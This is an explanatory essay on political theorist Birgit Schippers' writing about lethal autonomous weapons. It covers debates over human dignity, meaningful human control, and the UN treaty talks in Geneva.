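# Birgit Schippers on lethal autonomous weapons, killer robots and human dignity

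## What has Birgit Schippers written about autonomous weapons?

Birgit Schippers is a political theorist and human rights scholar who teaches law at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Between 2018 and 2020 she published a few texts that deal wholly or partly with autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Official documents use the terms "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) or "autonomous weapons systems" (AWS). Campaigners and journalists prefer "killer robots", which they sometimes also use for remote-controlled armed robots.

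A person operating a remotely piloted drone, possibly from another continent, watches the video feed, picks the target and decides to fire, so the drone is not autonomous in this sense. With an autonomous weapon, a person switches the system on and software matches what the sensors detect against a stored description of a target, so that person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss use the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, published by E-International Relations. They write that most research on remote warfare has focused on drones, while autonomous weapons raise new questions.

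States have discussed those questions in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for a binding agreement by 2026. *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026), an article on the Northern Irish politics blog Slugger O'Toole, reported that as of August 2026 the expert group, which had to work by consensus, had one session left before the treaty's review conference in November.

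Schippers came to this debate from political philosophy. The University of Strathclyde lists a degree in political science from the Freie Universität Berlin (1994) and a doctorate from Queen's University Belfast (2005). Her doctorate was in feminist theory and led to two books, on the philosopher and psychoanalyst Julia Kristeva (2011) and on the philosopher Judith Butler (2014). She wrote about weapons as a human rights theorist, while teaching politics at St Mary's University College Belfast and before she moved into law, completing a Master of Laws in 2022. Her starting point therefore differs from that of most of the literature, which comes largely from military lawyers, just-war philosophers and engineers.

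### The Dallas robot

The earliest of these texts, *Security in the age of killer robots*, appeared on 1 June 2018 in *eolas*, an Irish public policy magazine. Schippers opens it with a police operation in Dallas in July 2016. After a gunman killed five police officers during a protest over police shootings, the police fixed an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot up to him and set off the explosive. Security experts and law enforcement officials could not recall any earlier case of police deploying a robot with lethal intent, according to the Associated Press report *Killer robot used by Dallas police opens ethical debate* (Liedtke and Fowler, 2016).

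The Dallas police chief, David Brown, defended the decision, saying the alternatives would have put officers in great danger. The mayor agreed and said he would do the same again. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, said, "Extreme emergencies shouldn't define the scope of more ordinary situations". William Cohen, who had helped design a similar military robot, wondered where police would now draw the line between sending in a machine and continuing to negotiate.

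After discussing Dallas, Schippers turns to a concern that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had raised, that such robots make lethal force easier to use and so more frequent. Writing for the ACLU, Stanley (2016) argued in *The Use of Killer Robots By Police* that a robot lets police apply deadly force with less effort and less risk to themselves, and that the machines will get cheaper. Stanley was writing five months after a single incident, so the increase in lethal force was a prediction rather than a finding. It was plausible, though, because surplus military robots were already reaching American police forces through a Defense Department programme, and the law-review article *Policing Police Robots* expected police departments to argue that they needed better ones in case criminals and terrorists armed themselves with robots first.

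The choice of a police case matters because police work falls under human rights law, which permits intentional killing only where it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. In war, a soldier may lawfully attack an enemy fighter who poses no threat at that moment. An officer operating a robot by remote control is in no danger, so he cannot plead self-defence, but he can still plead danger to bystanders, or to the colleagues who would otherwise have to approach. Brown's defence was of the latter kind. It is a fair defence, but it does not answer Cohen's question, because a robot that keeps everyone at a safe distance may also allow the police to wait.

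The article's keywords in the university's record include "law enforcement situations" and "constitutional rights" as well as the expected "killer robots". That emphasis was unusual in 2018, when diplomats were discussing the battlefield, but the wider debate has since moved towards it. Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), delivered to a committee of the Irish parliament, includes law enforcement operations alongside armed conflict in the campaign for a new treaty. The choice of negotiating forum matters because the CCW applies to armed conflict, so an agreement under it would leave a case like Dallas to national law.

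### Two obstacles to agreement

In her introduction, Schippers writes that agreement about killer robots is hard to reach because people disagree on what "autonomy" means and because the line between legitimate use and abuse is blurred.

Autonomy is harder to define than the usual definition suggests. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can "select and engage targets" without further intervention by a human operator. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, calls this the most commonly cited state definition and notes that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also used it as a starting point. The same article reports the scholar Heather Roff's objection that "select" and "engage" are both open to interpretation. For example, if a missile flies to an area and homes in on whatever radar is transmitting there, one can say that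 the missile selected the radar, or equally that the officer who launched it selected "enemy radars in this area" and the missile merely found one.

Britain's Ministry of Defence defined "autonomous" much more narrowly in 2011, reserving the word for systems able to understand a commander's broader intent. The Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles, and the Patriot air-defence system have both been in service for decades. They seem to meet the American wording, since in their automatic modes they can pick out and fire at targets by themselves, but they don't meet the 2011 British wording because they can't understand a commander's intent.

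*Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), sorts the rival definitions by what they measure. Some are based on the relationship between person and weapon: whether a human is "in the loop", with sole authority to decide when to use it, or merely supervises a weapon that acts by itself. Others, like the British definition, are based on how sophisticated the machine is. A third group is based on which functions the machine performs alone, so a drone might be autonomous in navigation but not in attack. States could not agree on a single definition at their 2017 meeting in Geneva, and DIIS attributes the differences partly to ethics and partly to what each state can build and wants to keep. What states can build and want to keep probably matters most, because a government that defines autonomous weapons narrowly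 enough can support a ban on them without giving up anything it owns.

The Dallas robot falls outside all of these definitions, because officers steered it by remote control and people identified the target and set off the charge. The Associated Press headline still used the term "killer robot", and the report referred loosely to "remote and semi-autonomous devices". The case that opens Schippers' article is therefore not an example of an autonomous weapon, but it shows fairly well why the definition causes trouble. The ACLU's worry about Dallas depends on distance and cost, not autonomy, so a treaty banning weapons that choose their own targets would not address it. Anyone who wants the law to cover both kinds of machine needs a separate argument for each.

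Even a perfect definition would leave the line between legitimate use and abuse blurred. The Dallas machine was meant to save lives by dealing with bombs, and the officers turned it into a weapon by adding an explosive. No rule about the device could have separated the rescue tool from the weapon, since they were the same object. It is also unclear which killings would be acceptable. Many people who accept the killing of an armed man who had just shot five officers would reject the same method against a burglar who refuses to come out, and there is no obvious place to draw the line between those cases.

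One can object that this is not unique to robots. A police pistol also has legitimate and abusive uses, and the law addresses this by regulating when officers may fire. But on the ACLU's reasoning, existing rules were developed for weapons that put their user at some risk. If so, the blurred line is more a reason to write rules about use than to ban a class of machine.

### Rogue robots or human users?

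Schippers returned to the blurred line a month later, on 4 July 2018, in an article for The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. *Why technology puts human rights at risk* (2018) is about artificial intelligence in general, and weapons are one case among several, but it contains the clearest statement of her own position from these years.

Schippers begins with what she calls a real fear, that more autonomous machines will undermine the status of humans, and notes that it is unclear who would be responsible for the harm. But she questions the usual focus on rogue robots, writing that she is "not sure" concern for human rights should rest there. She argues that people should worry instead about how humans use robots and AI, and about their deployment in "unjust and unequal" political, military, economic and social settings. She considers this worry particularly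 pertinent to lethal autonomous weapons, and cites Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who feared that such weapons would make life-and-death decisions with little or no human control.

Her other military example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse footage from surveillance drones. Google worked on it until protests by its employees and others led the company not to renew the contract. The project involved no autonomous weapon, but Schippers is concerned that such analysis can serve extrajudicial killing. A company might use the same techniques to sort holiday photographs. Schippers calls this capacity of one technology to serve both good and bad ends "dual use". She considers it the crux of the matter, saying that it "blurs the line between beneficent and malicious practices". She finds voluntary codes of ethics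 commendable but insufficient, and wants enforceable legislation.

These two views of the danger are in some tension. If the danger lies in what people do with machines, a remotely controlled weapon is as bad as an autonomous one when an unjust state uses it, and autonomy is irrelevant to the argument. If Heyns is right, handing over the decision is itself dangerous, even when a just state does it. Schippers does not choose between these views in the article. They can be partly reconciled by treating the decision to field an autonomous weapon as a human use of technology, for which governments and companies are answerable as they are for any other. But this leaves open whether a just state may field one.

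Events since 2018 support her emphasis on human users. Slugger O'Toole cites the Ukrainian city of Kherson, where drones have killed civilians and humans, who are clearly responsible, made the decisions. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have protected those civilians, though it would still address one of several dangers.

### The handbook chapter and the lockdown drones

Her academic work on the subject is "Autonomous Weapons Systems and Ethics in International Relations", chapter 22 of 27 in *The Routledge Handbook to Rethinking Ethics in International Relations* (2020), which she edited and introduced. Routledge describes the book as a response to demand for scholarship that challenges established approaches to international ethics. It lists the chapter without an abstract, and the title suggests a survey of the field but doesn't indicate what she argues.

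The chapter's position in the book is more informative, since Schippers is both the book's editor and the chapter's author. It is in the part on technology, after chapters on border technologies, mass surveillance and "Drones and the Ethics of War", and before one on big data in humanitarian aid. Drones and autonomous weapons have separate chapters, which fits the distinction between remote control and autonomy. The chapter on autonomous weapons is also grouped with chapters on systems for watching and sorting people, rather than with those on humanitarian intervention and private war in the final part, on global security. The 2018 passage on Project Maven also associates autonomous weapons with systems for watching and sorting people.

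*Coronavirus* (Schippers, 2020), published by The Conversation on 26 May 2020, discusses unarmed police drones during the pandemic lockdowns. Police in England had filmed visitors to a national park. Near Athens, the authorities used a drone with a loudspeaker to broadcast distancing rules over a beach. Elsewhere, officials used such drones to shame people in public, which Schippers says "violates people's dignity". She feared that police might reuse images gathered for health reasons, and that the surveillance would outlast the emergency. She calls for measures to be lawful, necessary, proportionate and time-limited, with independent ethics reviews and human rights impact assessments, but she does not call for a ban on the drones. This is how she would deal with the blurred line of 2018, at least for unarmed machines, though a time limit or a review after the event does far less for someone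 whom a weapon has already killed.

In an undated edition of *In Focus*, a programme on the Belfast television station NVTV, Schippers discussed drones in war and in domestic surveillance with Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a prominent critic of autonomous weapons. She also wrote a jacket endorsement for Bode and Huelss's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, praising their analysis of the political, legal and ethical challenges that arise from "human-machine interaction and the weaponisation of artificial intelligence". The endorsement is only a few lines long, so it is slight evidence of her views, but it shows that she was still following the subject after her own chapter.

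By then she was mainly interested in other subjects. She had published a magazine article on facial recognition in December 2018, six months after the one on killer robots. In a profile from her Belfast years, Women on Air's *Birgit Schippers*, she lists biometric surveillance, algorithmic prediction and data-driven technologies as her areas of focus, then adds that she has "also" written on autonomous weapons and drones. Her current university page, University of Strathclyde's *Dr Birgit Schippers*, describes her work on the ethics of lethal autonomous weapons as "previous research" on which her present work builds. Her present work centres on biometrics, online disinformation and the regulation of AI. One project still concerns armed conflict, examining how courts and investigators can use satellite images and similar public data as evidence of human rights abuses and violations of the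 laws of war.

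## Does letting a machine decide to kill violate human dignity?

Schippers used the word "dignity" in her 2020 article on lockdown drones, but to discuss public shaming rather than killing. Her 2018 articles approach armed machines through other ideas. The keywords for *Security in the age of killer robots* include civil and political liberties, but not dignity. Her article for The Conversation comes closer to the subject because it takes seriously the fear about the status of humans and refers to Christof Heyns, for whom dignity is central. This does not show that she accepts the argument behind that fear.

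In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of her handbook, Schippers (2020) presents a "relational perspective" on ethics, which starts from encounters with others. This description applies to the whole book, not specifically to her chapter on weapons. In 2019 her college in Belfast gave her £750 to attend a meeting in Geneva of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. Some states had already taken up the dignity argument in that group, as Ariadna Pop reports in *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). How close Schippers is to the argument depends on which version is meant.

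Dignity here means the worth each person has simply by being a person, which others must respect. The idea comes mainly from Immanuel Kant, who argued that anything with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, whereas persons have dignity and are irreplaceable. Applying the idea to soldiers sounds odd, because the enemy may lawfully kill them at almost any moment. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) argues that in war, the right to life protects people against arbitrary, unaccountable or otherwise inhumane killing. On this view, dignity is arguably more basic than the right to life, because people can forfeit the right to life more easily.

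### The argument and its versions

One can set out the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, including an enemy soldier whom they may lawfully kill.
2. A killing respects that worth only if whoever decides on it can understand that the target is a person, and what the death would mean.
3. A machine cannot understand these things.
4. When an autonomous weapon kills, the machine makes the decision.

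Therefore, killing someone with an autonomous weapon violates that person's dignity, even if the target is lawful and the weapon harms nobody else.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Few people in this debate deny that enemy soldiers have dignity, and it is fair to say that software which matches sensor data against a stored description understands nothing about death. Most of the disagreement is about whether respect requires the decider to understand death, and whether the machine really decides anything.

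Heyns (2017) treats the question as one of human rights, particularly the rights to life and dignity. He is concerned only with force used against people, so he excludes systems that only shoot down missiles. In 2013 he had argued that a machine with the power to decide who dies reduces people to objects. *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, a philosophical paper critical of the dignity argument, quotes his phrase for this, "death by algorithm". Heyns also makes a separate objection that connects the right to life with accountability.

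The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a killing can be legitimate only if a human being has judged whether to take this life in these circumstances. In his view, software that applies a rule is not exercising judgment. A defendant might similarly object to a machine that convicts people from a database, even if its verdict on him was correct. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reports a closely related view, that people must be involved enough to keep a direct link between their intention and what the weapon eventually does.

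Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge, warns that algorithms "would translate human lives into numerical values" and so reduce people to objects. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the Geneva meeting that machines cannot truly appreciate the value of human life because they are inanimate. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots calls the reduction of people to data "digital dehumanisation", and the Dutch peace organisation PAX used the same phrase in *Machines should not decide on life and death*.

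Docherty's version is probably the weakest as it stands. Military planners already put numbers on lives when they estimate how many civilians an air strike will kill. The law more or less requires them to, since it forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain. Putting a number on people's lives does not by itself dehumanise them. The objection has to be that the weapon fires without anyone who knows what the number stands for looking at it first, which brings Docherty's position close to Asaro's.

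### Why put dignity first?

Opponents of autonomous weapons have often led with the objection that the weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, rather than with dignity. If so, the weapons break the rule of distinction, which allows attacks only on military targets. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the same rule helped campaigners to stigmatise anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. But if this is why autonomous weapons are unacceptable, they would become acceptable once they could tell soldiers from civilians.

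That may not take long in easy settings. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) contrasts a weapon hunting individual fighters in a crowded city with one defending a ship against incoming strike aircraft. It is much easier to imagine the ship's weapon staying within the law. The article suggests this is why opponents increasingly favour objections that do not depend on the state of the technology.

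Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to put dignity first because the dignity objection has no "technological fix". A better camera can help a weapon recognise a rifle, but the weapon still wouldn't understand what killing the man who carries it would mean. The rule of distinction, which prohibits attacks on civilians, doesn't protect enemy soldiers, but Human Rights Watch, in a report with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, extends the dignity claim to "civilians or combatants". The clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* also lists the protection of dignity among the reasons for keeping weapons under human control.

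This strategy has drawbacks. The dignity argument takes at least a page to explain, so it is harder to convey than a photograph of a child who has lost a leg to a landmine. Technical progress could also weaken the argument, because it rests on the claim that machines cannot understand death. Defense One also considers the reply that the moral reflection could lie in the weapon's design. On that view, the engineers and lawyers who decide what the weapon may attack do the thinking in advance, and the machine doesn't need to understand anything.

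### One soldier, two deaths

Suppose a soldier is driving an ammunition truck towards the front at night. An observer spots the truck and radios its position to a gun crew fifteen kilometres away, and their shell kills the driver. In a second case, an officer launches an autonomous weapon with instructions to destroy any ammunition truck in that valley during the next hour. The software finds a match, and the explosion kills the same driver. Both attacks are lawful, neither harms anyone else, and he dies equally quickly. Does the second attack violate his dignity in a way the first does not?

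In the artillery attack, someone decided to attack this truck, there and then. The officer with the autonomous weapon decided to attack trucks of a certain kind, and nobody decided about this one. The difference can't be that something without understanding killed him, because a shell has no understanding either. Nor is it that the gunners saw him as a person, since they had a set of coordinates.

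That difference is real, but it is smaller than the phrase "letting a machine decide" suggests, and it doesn't separate autonomous weapons from all older ones. Artillery crews sometimes shell a crossroads through the night on the chance that enemy drivers are using it, without anyone deciding to kill a particular driver. A landmine kills whoever sets it off. If killing people without deciding about each of them violates dignity, then so does shelling the crossroads. Some people will accept this, but their objection then applies to a whole way of fighting, of which autonomous weapons are only the latest example.

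The observer can also change his mind. If the driver jumps out with his hands up, the observer can tell the gunners to stop, as the law requires. Soldiers sometimes hold back even where the law would let them kill. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot at an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who doubts that dignity explains what is wrong with autonomous weapons, thinks this ability to refrain is worth preserving. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon gives up that ability before knowing who the target will be.

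This seems to deserve more weight than the complaint about numbers, because it identifies something the driver actually loses, a small chance of mercy. But that chance also ends when someone fires a shell, since nobody can call it back. The shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, though, while an autonomous weapon may search for hours. People who are free to do better than their orders are also free to do worse, for example by taking revenge, which an autonomous weapon cannot do.

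Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, look for a concern about autonomous weapons that does not apply equally to long-distance weapons guided by humans. They propose that soldiers on both sides have a kind of contract with each other. Each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to other human beings, who can understand the value of what they are taking. An officer cannot pass this permission on to a robot. On this account, the gunners had the driver's permission to kill him and the autonomous weapon did not, so the officer who launched it showed him disrespect. The proposal does distinguish the two deaths. Its weak point is that no soldier ever signs such a contract, and its terms could just as easily cover any lawful weapon an enemy officer chooses to use.

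### Who does the killing?

The contract theory also assumes that the robot, not the officer, is the attacker. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) shows why this assumption matters. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, looks for the wrong in the relationship between attacker and target. He draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, hostility is something one person directs at another, and that an attacker must be able to justify it to the target as a person. If a robot does the killing, nobody is on the attacking side of that relationship, and the target is denied even the respect due to an enemy.

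If the robot is only the means by which the officer kills, however, there is a person on the attacking side, as there is with artillery. Sparrow says that whether the officer shows disrespect by choosing this means then depends on an account of respect that is "essentially conventional". The treatment of the dead follows conventions of this kind. Different societies bury, burn or expose bodies, but people in each society know what would count as an insult. Sparrow concludes that the theoretical case against autonomous weapons is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban.

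Most of what we know about current weapons favours the view that they are means. An officer chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, and the software carries out a search. Saying that the software "decides" is shorthand, and the argument's fourth premise relies heavily on it. So the dignity argument is probably best understood in Sparrow's form, which rests on convention. This makes it more modest, because conventions change, and soldiers might come to regard death by autonomous weapon as they now regard death by artillery. But a treaty can strengthen a convention, and people may have good reasons to keep one, such as wanting killing to remain something that a person has to face doing.

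*Non-conscious on conscious violence* reaches a similar conclusion but is more sceptical. It argues that the most prominent arguments fail to show that killing by a non-conscious machine necessarily violates dignity. It holds that we must settle the underlying question of how we can express our respect for conscious life before we can rely on the dignity argument.

### What critics find missing

Pop asks what it means to say that autonomous weapons are incompatible with human dignity. She considers an answer from Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn, who appeal to Kant's idea that nobody should treat human beings as mere objects. They accept that machines sometimes kill people by accident, but write that to give a programmed machine the ability to "decide" to kill "is to abandon the concept of human dignity". But Kant's principle seems to condemn too much, since the gunners also treated the truck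 driver as an object, an obstacle on a map. A defender of Johnson and Axinn can reply that the gunners could at least have thought of him as a man and acted on that thought, but this reply relies on the possibility of mercy rather than on anything the gunners did.

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, is more sympathetic to the case against these weapons but reluctant to base it on dignity. Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons and technologies do so too. She therefore advises opponents to combine several kinds of objection, including the risk that the weapons make war more likely. The overlap with other weapons and technologies is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants dignity to justify a ban on autonomous weapons alone, although a fault does not become acceptable because others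 share it.

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that those who want a prohibition need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. Landmines also kill without a human decision about the individual target, so that property isn't unique to autonomous weapons. A naval gun that shoots at missiles selects its targets by software, but no human is targeted, so software selection doesn't always conflict with dignity. A defender of a ban can reply that treaties rarely follow moral lines so exactly. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, though no one thinks that number marks a moral boundary. Still, a government asked to give up a useful weapon on grounds of dignity can fairly ask why other weapons are still allowed.

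There is also an argument that autonomous weapons might serve dignity. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* (2024), in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces*, notes that imprecise weapons have left many soldiers to die slowly and without medical care. A more precise weapon that killed at once might be preferable for dignity. This argument uses "dignity" in a different sense. A person can die without degradation and still be treated with contempt, as the victim of a painless poisoning would be. The benefit also comes from precision rather than autonomy, so a precise weapon under human control would offer it too.

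### The responsible combatant

Kahn thinks dignity is still relevant despite these problems, but he proposes a different test, under which an autonomous weapon respects dignity if it acts as a responsible combatant would. The test concerns the weapon's conduct, so the weapon need not understand what death means. In the valley, it would have to hold its fire if the driver surrendered, or if the blast would kill a disproportionate number of civilians. If it did this reliably, it would give the driver the treatment he could demand from a decent human enemy.

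This test has the advantage that trials can partly show whether a weapon passes it. It also gives the right answer about the ship, whose defences hardly seem to insult the pilots of the attacking aircraft. But it makes the objection one that better technology can answer, which Rosert and Sauer wanted to avoid. It is also unclear how much mercy a responsible combatant shows. Orwell had no duty to spare the man with the trousers, and a soldier who fired would not have been irresponsible. If the test requires only what duty requires, a weapon may pass it and still remove the chance of mercy. If it requires more, someone has to specify in advance when an enemy looks too human to shoot, which is close to a contradiction.

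### Where Schippers fits

In her articles, Schippers is closer to Sparrow's conventional account than to the view that the machine itself wrongs its target. She emphasizes the human users and so treats the robot as a means. Her remark about lockdown drones fits this too, since a drone cannot shame anyone by itself. The relational ethics of her handbook also focuses on what happens between people, though it is compatible with many different conclusions about weapons.

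Her use of Heyns suggests the opposite, since he fears handing over the decision itself, but she cites him without adopting his argument from dignity. The position that best fits both is that people can violate the dignity of others by choosing to kill them in this way. This is an inference from what she wrote about robots and drones in general, and she could hold this position whether she accepts or rejects Kahn's test.

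## How much human control over a weapon is enough?

In her 2018 article for The Conversation, Schippers cites Heyns's fear of losing human control. She finds the fear pertinent but sets no minimum, so it's unclear whether she thinks a person should choose every target, approve every strike, or just be able to switch the weapon off. She calls for enforceable legislation on artificial intelligence in general, which could either ban autonomous weapons or regulate them. In her 2020 article on police drones, she proposed limits on their use rather than a ban. That suggests she leans towards regulation, but those drones were unarmed, and many people who would allow them under regulation would still ban autonomous weapons.

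### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Most critics of autonomous weapons use the standard of "meaningful human control", which came from campaigners rather than from Schippers. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the British group Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate. The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. It argued in a series of reports and policy papers that international law requires meaningful human control over each attack.

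The phrase "meaningful human control" soon gained support across the range of opinion, unlike the call for a ban, probably in part because it was vague and nobody wants to argue against meaningful control. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the Geneva meeting that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots saw requiring such control and prohibiting the weapons as "two sides of the same coin". But a government that counts a general's approval of a mission as control could accept the same wording and keep its weapons.

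Heather Roff and Richard Moyes tried to develop the idea further. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing written in partnership with Article 36 for a meeting of experts in Geneva, treated it as a general approach to controlling AI in weapons. Four conditions recur in the literature on the phrase:

1. The weapon behaves predictably and reliably.
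2. The person using it has accurate information about the weapon, the target and the surroundings.
3. That person has time to judge, and can still step in.
4. Somebody will answer for the result.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think the conditions for meaningful control should come from the arguments against autonomous weapons, namely that these weapons would break the laws of war, leave nobody accountable and violate human dignity. Control is perfunctory if it does nothing about those problems. To prevent unlawful attacks, the person in control must be able to catch the machine's mistakes. Respecting human dignity requires a person to make any decision to kill, and not merely be present when it happens.

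### Approving a target in seconds

Suppose software scans drone video of a road and marks any vehicle it classifies as a military truck. Each mark appears on an operator's screen, and the weapon fires only if he presses a button within ten seconds.

A thousand vehicles use the road that day, and ten of them are military. The software identifies all ten, but it also wrongly marks about ten of the 990 civilian vehicles, or one per cent, as military. It has classified 99 per cent of the traffic correctly, but about half of the vehicles on the operator's screen are civilian. To prevent unlawful attacks, he has to reject about ten of the twenty.

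The weapon arguably meets the condition of reliability, at least on paper, but the operator's information is much worse. He sees a grainy outline with a mark around it, but not which features the software matched, or whether the man at the wheel is a farmer. He can always step in and refuse the strike, but ten seconds is only enough time to press a button, not to check a second camera or call someone who knows the road. His name will be in the log, so somebody can be held to account for the strike, though it may not be fair to blame him.

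If the operator approves all twenty strikes, the outcome is the same as if the weapon had fired by itself. His control is only formal, like that of a clerk who signs every form put in front of him. Psychologists call the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestions automation bias, and it is likely to be worse when the operator is busy or the machine has usually been right.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The soldiers at the controls had about a minute to decide, and they accepted the classification.

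Ten seconds can be enough if the operator has watched the road all morning and knows that the army has closed it to civilians. An officer who launches a fully autonomous weapon over an empty stretch of sea may also know more about what it will hit than the operator knows about what is on his screen. Control seems to depend less on whether someone presses a button for each strike than on what that person knows and could still change.

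Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counted a weapon with a human supervisor as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Enemark goes further in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to a UK parliamentary committee. He complains that people sometimes justify a weapon by saying it is not "fully autonomous", when handing over even some of its functions to AI might reduce human control to a morally unacceptable level.

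The operator must approve each strike, so his weapon is not autonomous on the usual definition, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover it. This is a serious gap because weapons of roughly this kind are already being used in war. Al-Monitor (2026) reports growing concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

### Practice before law

Bode and Huelss argue that military practice is already setting a low standard of human control, before any treaty has set a higher one. A norm can be a rule people have agreed on or simply what they have come to regard as normal. Armed forces have added automated functions to their weapons a few at a time over decades, each time leaving the crew a little less to decide. No one formally agreed that a minute was long enough for the soldiers at the Patriot's controls, but it became the usual way to run an air-defence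 battery, and a later designer can point to it as accepted practice.

Newer weapons may extend the pattern. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) note that armed forces have reportedly used more and more systems that could qualify as autonomous, such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. They argue for new legal norms, partly because the talks in Geneva had stalled.

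There are two reasons for caution about this argument. First, a practice becomes customary international law only if states also accept it as law. Second, most older air-defence systems fire at missiles and aircraft, where a human may be too slow to help. An army could accept brief supervision of these systems and still insist on much more before attacking people on a road. The argument is more convincing as an account of what states will agree to, because a government that has bought a weapon, trained its crews and used it for ten years is unlikely to sign a treaty banning it.

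Schippers' endorsement praises the "fresh and original perspective" of Bode and Huelss, but it doesn't commit her to their conclusion. The conclusion does fit her emphasis on human users, because they argue that the way armed forces use their machines lowers the standard of human control, even if no machine goes rogue.

### Is existing law enough?

Russia and the United States, among others, oppose a new binding agreement and say that existing law is sufficient. Campaigners sometimes underrate this argument. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. They also require commanders to do what is feasible to verify a target, so an army that gives its operator ten seconds and a bad picture may already be breaking the law. On this view, states should test how reliable each new weapon is and use it only where it can comply with the law.

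*Ethics and Armed Forces*, a military ethics journal, published a version of this case. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* accepts that an unreliable weapon threatens civilians, and that this should affect how, when and where armies use it. But it denies that unreliability supports any blanket conclusion about autonomous weapons. If the army closes the road to civilian traffic, the same software with the same error rate marks ten military trucks and nothing else. The weapon would be unlawful on the open road but probably lawful once the road is closed, so a rule based on reliability alone should restrict where armies use the weapon rather than ban it.

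The example also shows the limits of testing. A test can show that the software misclassifies one civilian vehicle in a hundred, but not how many civilian vehicles will be on the road on a given day, or whether the enemy will have disguised its trucks as civilian ones. Somebody has to know these things at the time, and much of the purpose of human control is to ensure that somebody does. Testing also doesn't address the dignity objection, which applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake.

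In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook agrees that autonomous weapons do not by their nature violate the laws of war, but considers them so different from earlier weapons that states should add a requirement of meaningful human control. The paper comes from the US Air Force's Air University, so the idea has support beyond campaigners.

It is reasonable to want a specific rule as well as a general one. Most countries prohibit dangerous driving and also have speed limits, because drivers disagree about what is dangerous and a number is easier to enforce. The law on verifying targets is general, like the rule against dangerous driving. It doesn't specify how long an autonomous weapon may search, over how large an area, or what its operator has to know, so each army can answer those questions in its own favour.

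### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed rules of this more specific kind. They would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict, and those that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, they would limit the kinds of target, the area and duration of an attack, and use where civilians are present. People would have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

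Human Rights Watch now supports a similar division. It would prohibit systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and allow others only under such control. This is more detailed than the 2018 "two sides of the same coin" position because it would let some autonomous weapons remain in use.

The proposal gives sensible answers in easy cases. Ships could keep guns that shoot down incoming missiles, while machines that target individual soldiers by their shape or body heat would be illegal. Ammunition trucks are a harder case. A weapon that searches a valley for them would probably be restricted rather than prohibited, because it targets vehicles, but it would also kill the drivers. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity could reasonably find this distinction arbitrary. The Red Cross can reply that limits on time and area would at least force an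 officer to know a good deal about the valley before launching the weapon.

### The result in Geneva

Diplomats have moved towards this two-part structure, but with softer wording. In a background paper that Human Rights Watch (2025) responded to, the chair of the expert group examined "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and asked states whether direct control was necessary. The term "context-appropriate" allows for the difference between an empty sea and a busy road, but it also lets a government argue that very little control was appropriate.

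In September 2025, 42 states declared that the draft was ready for formal negotiation. France, Germany and twelve other NATO members were among them, but Britain was not, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. The group's mandate was due to run out a year later. In March 2026 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, warned that "we will be overtaken by technological developments" if states waited, Al-Monitor reported.

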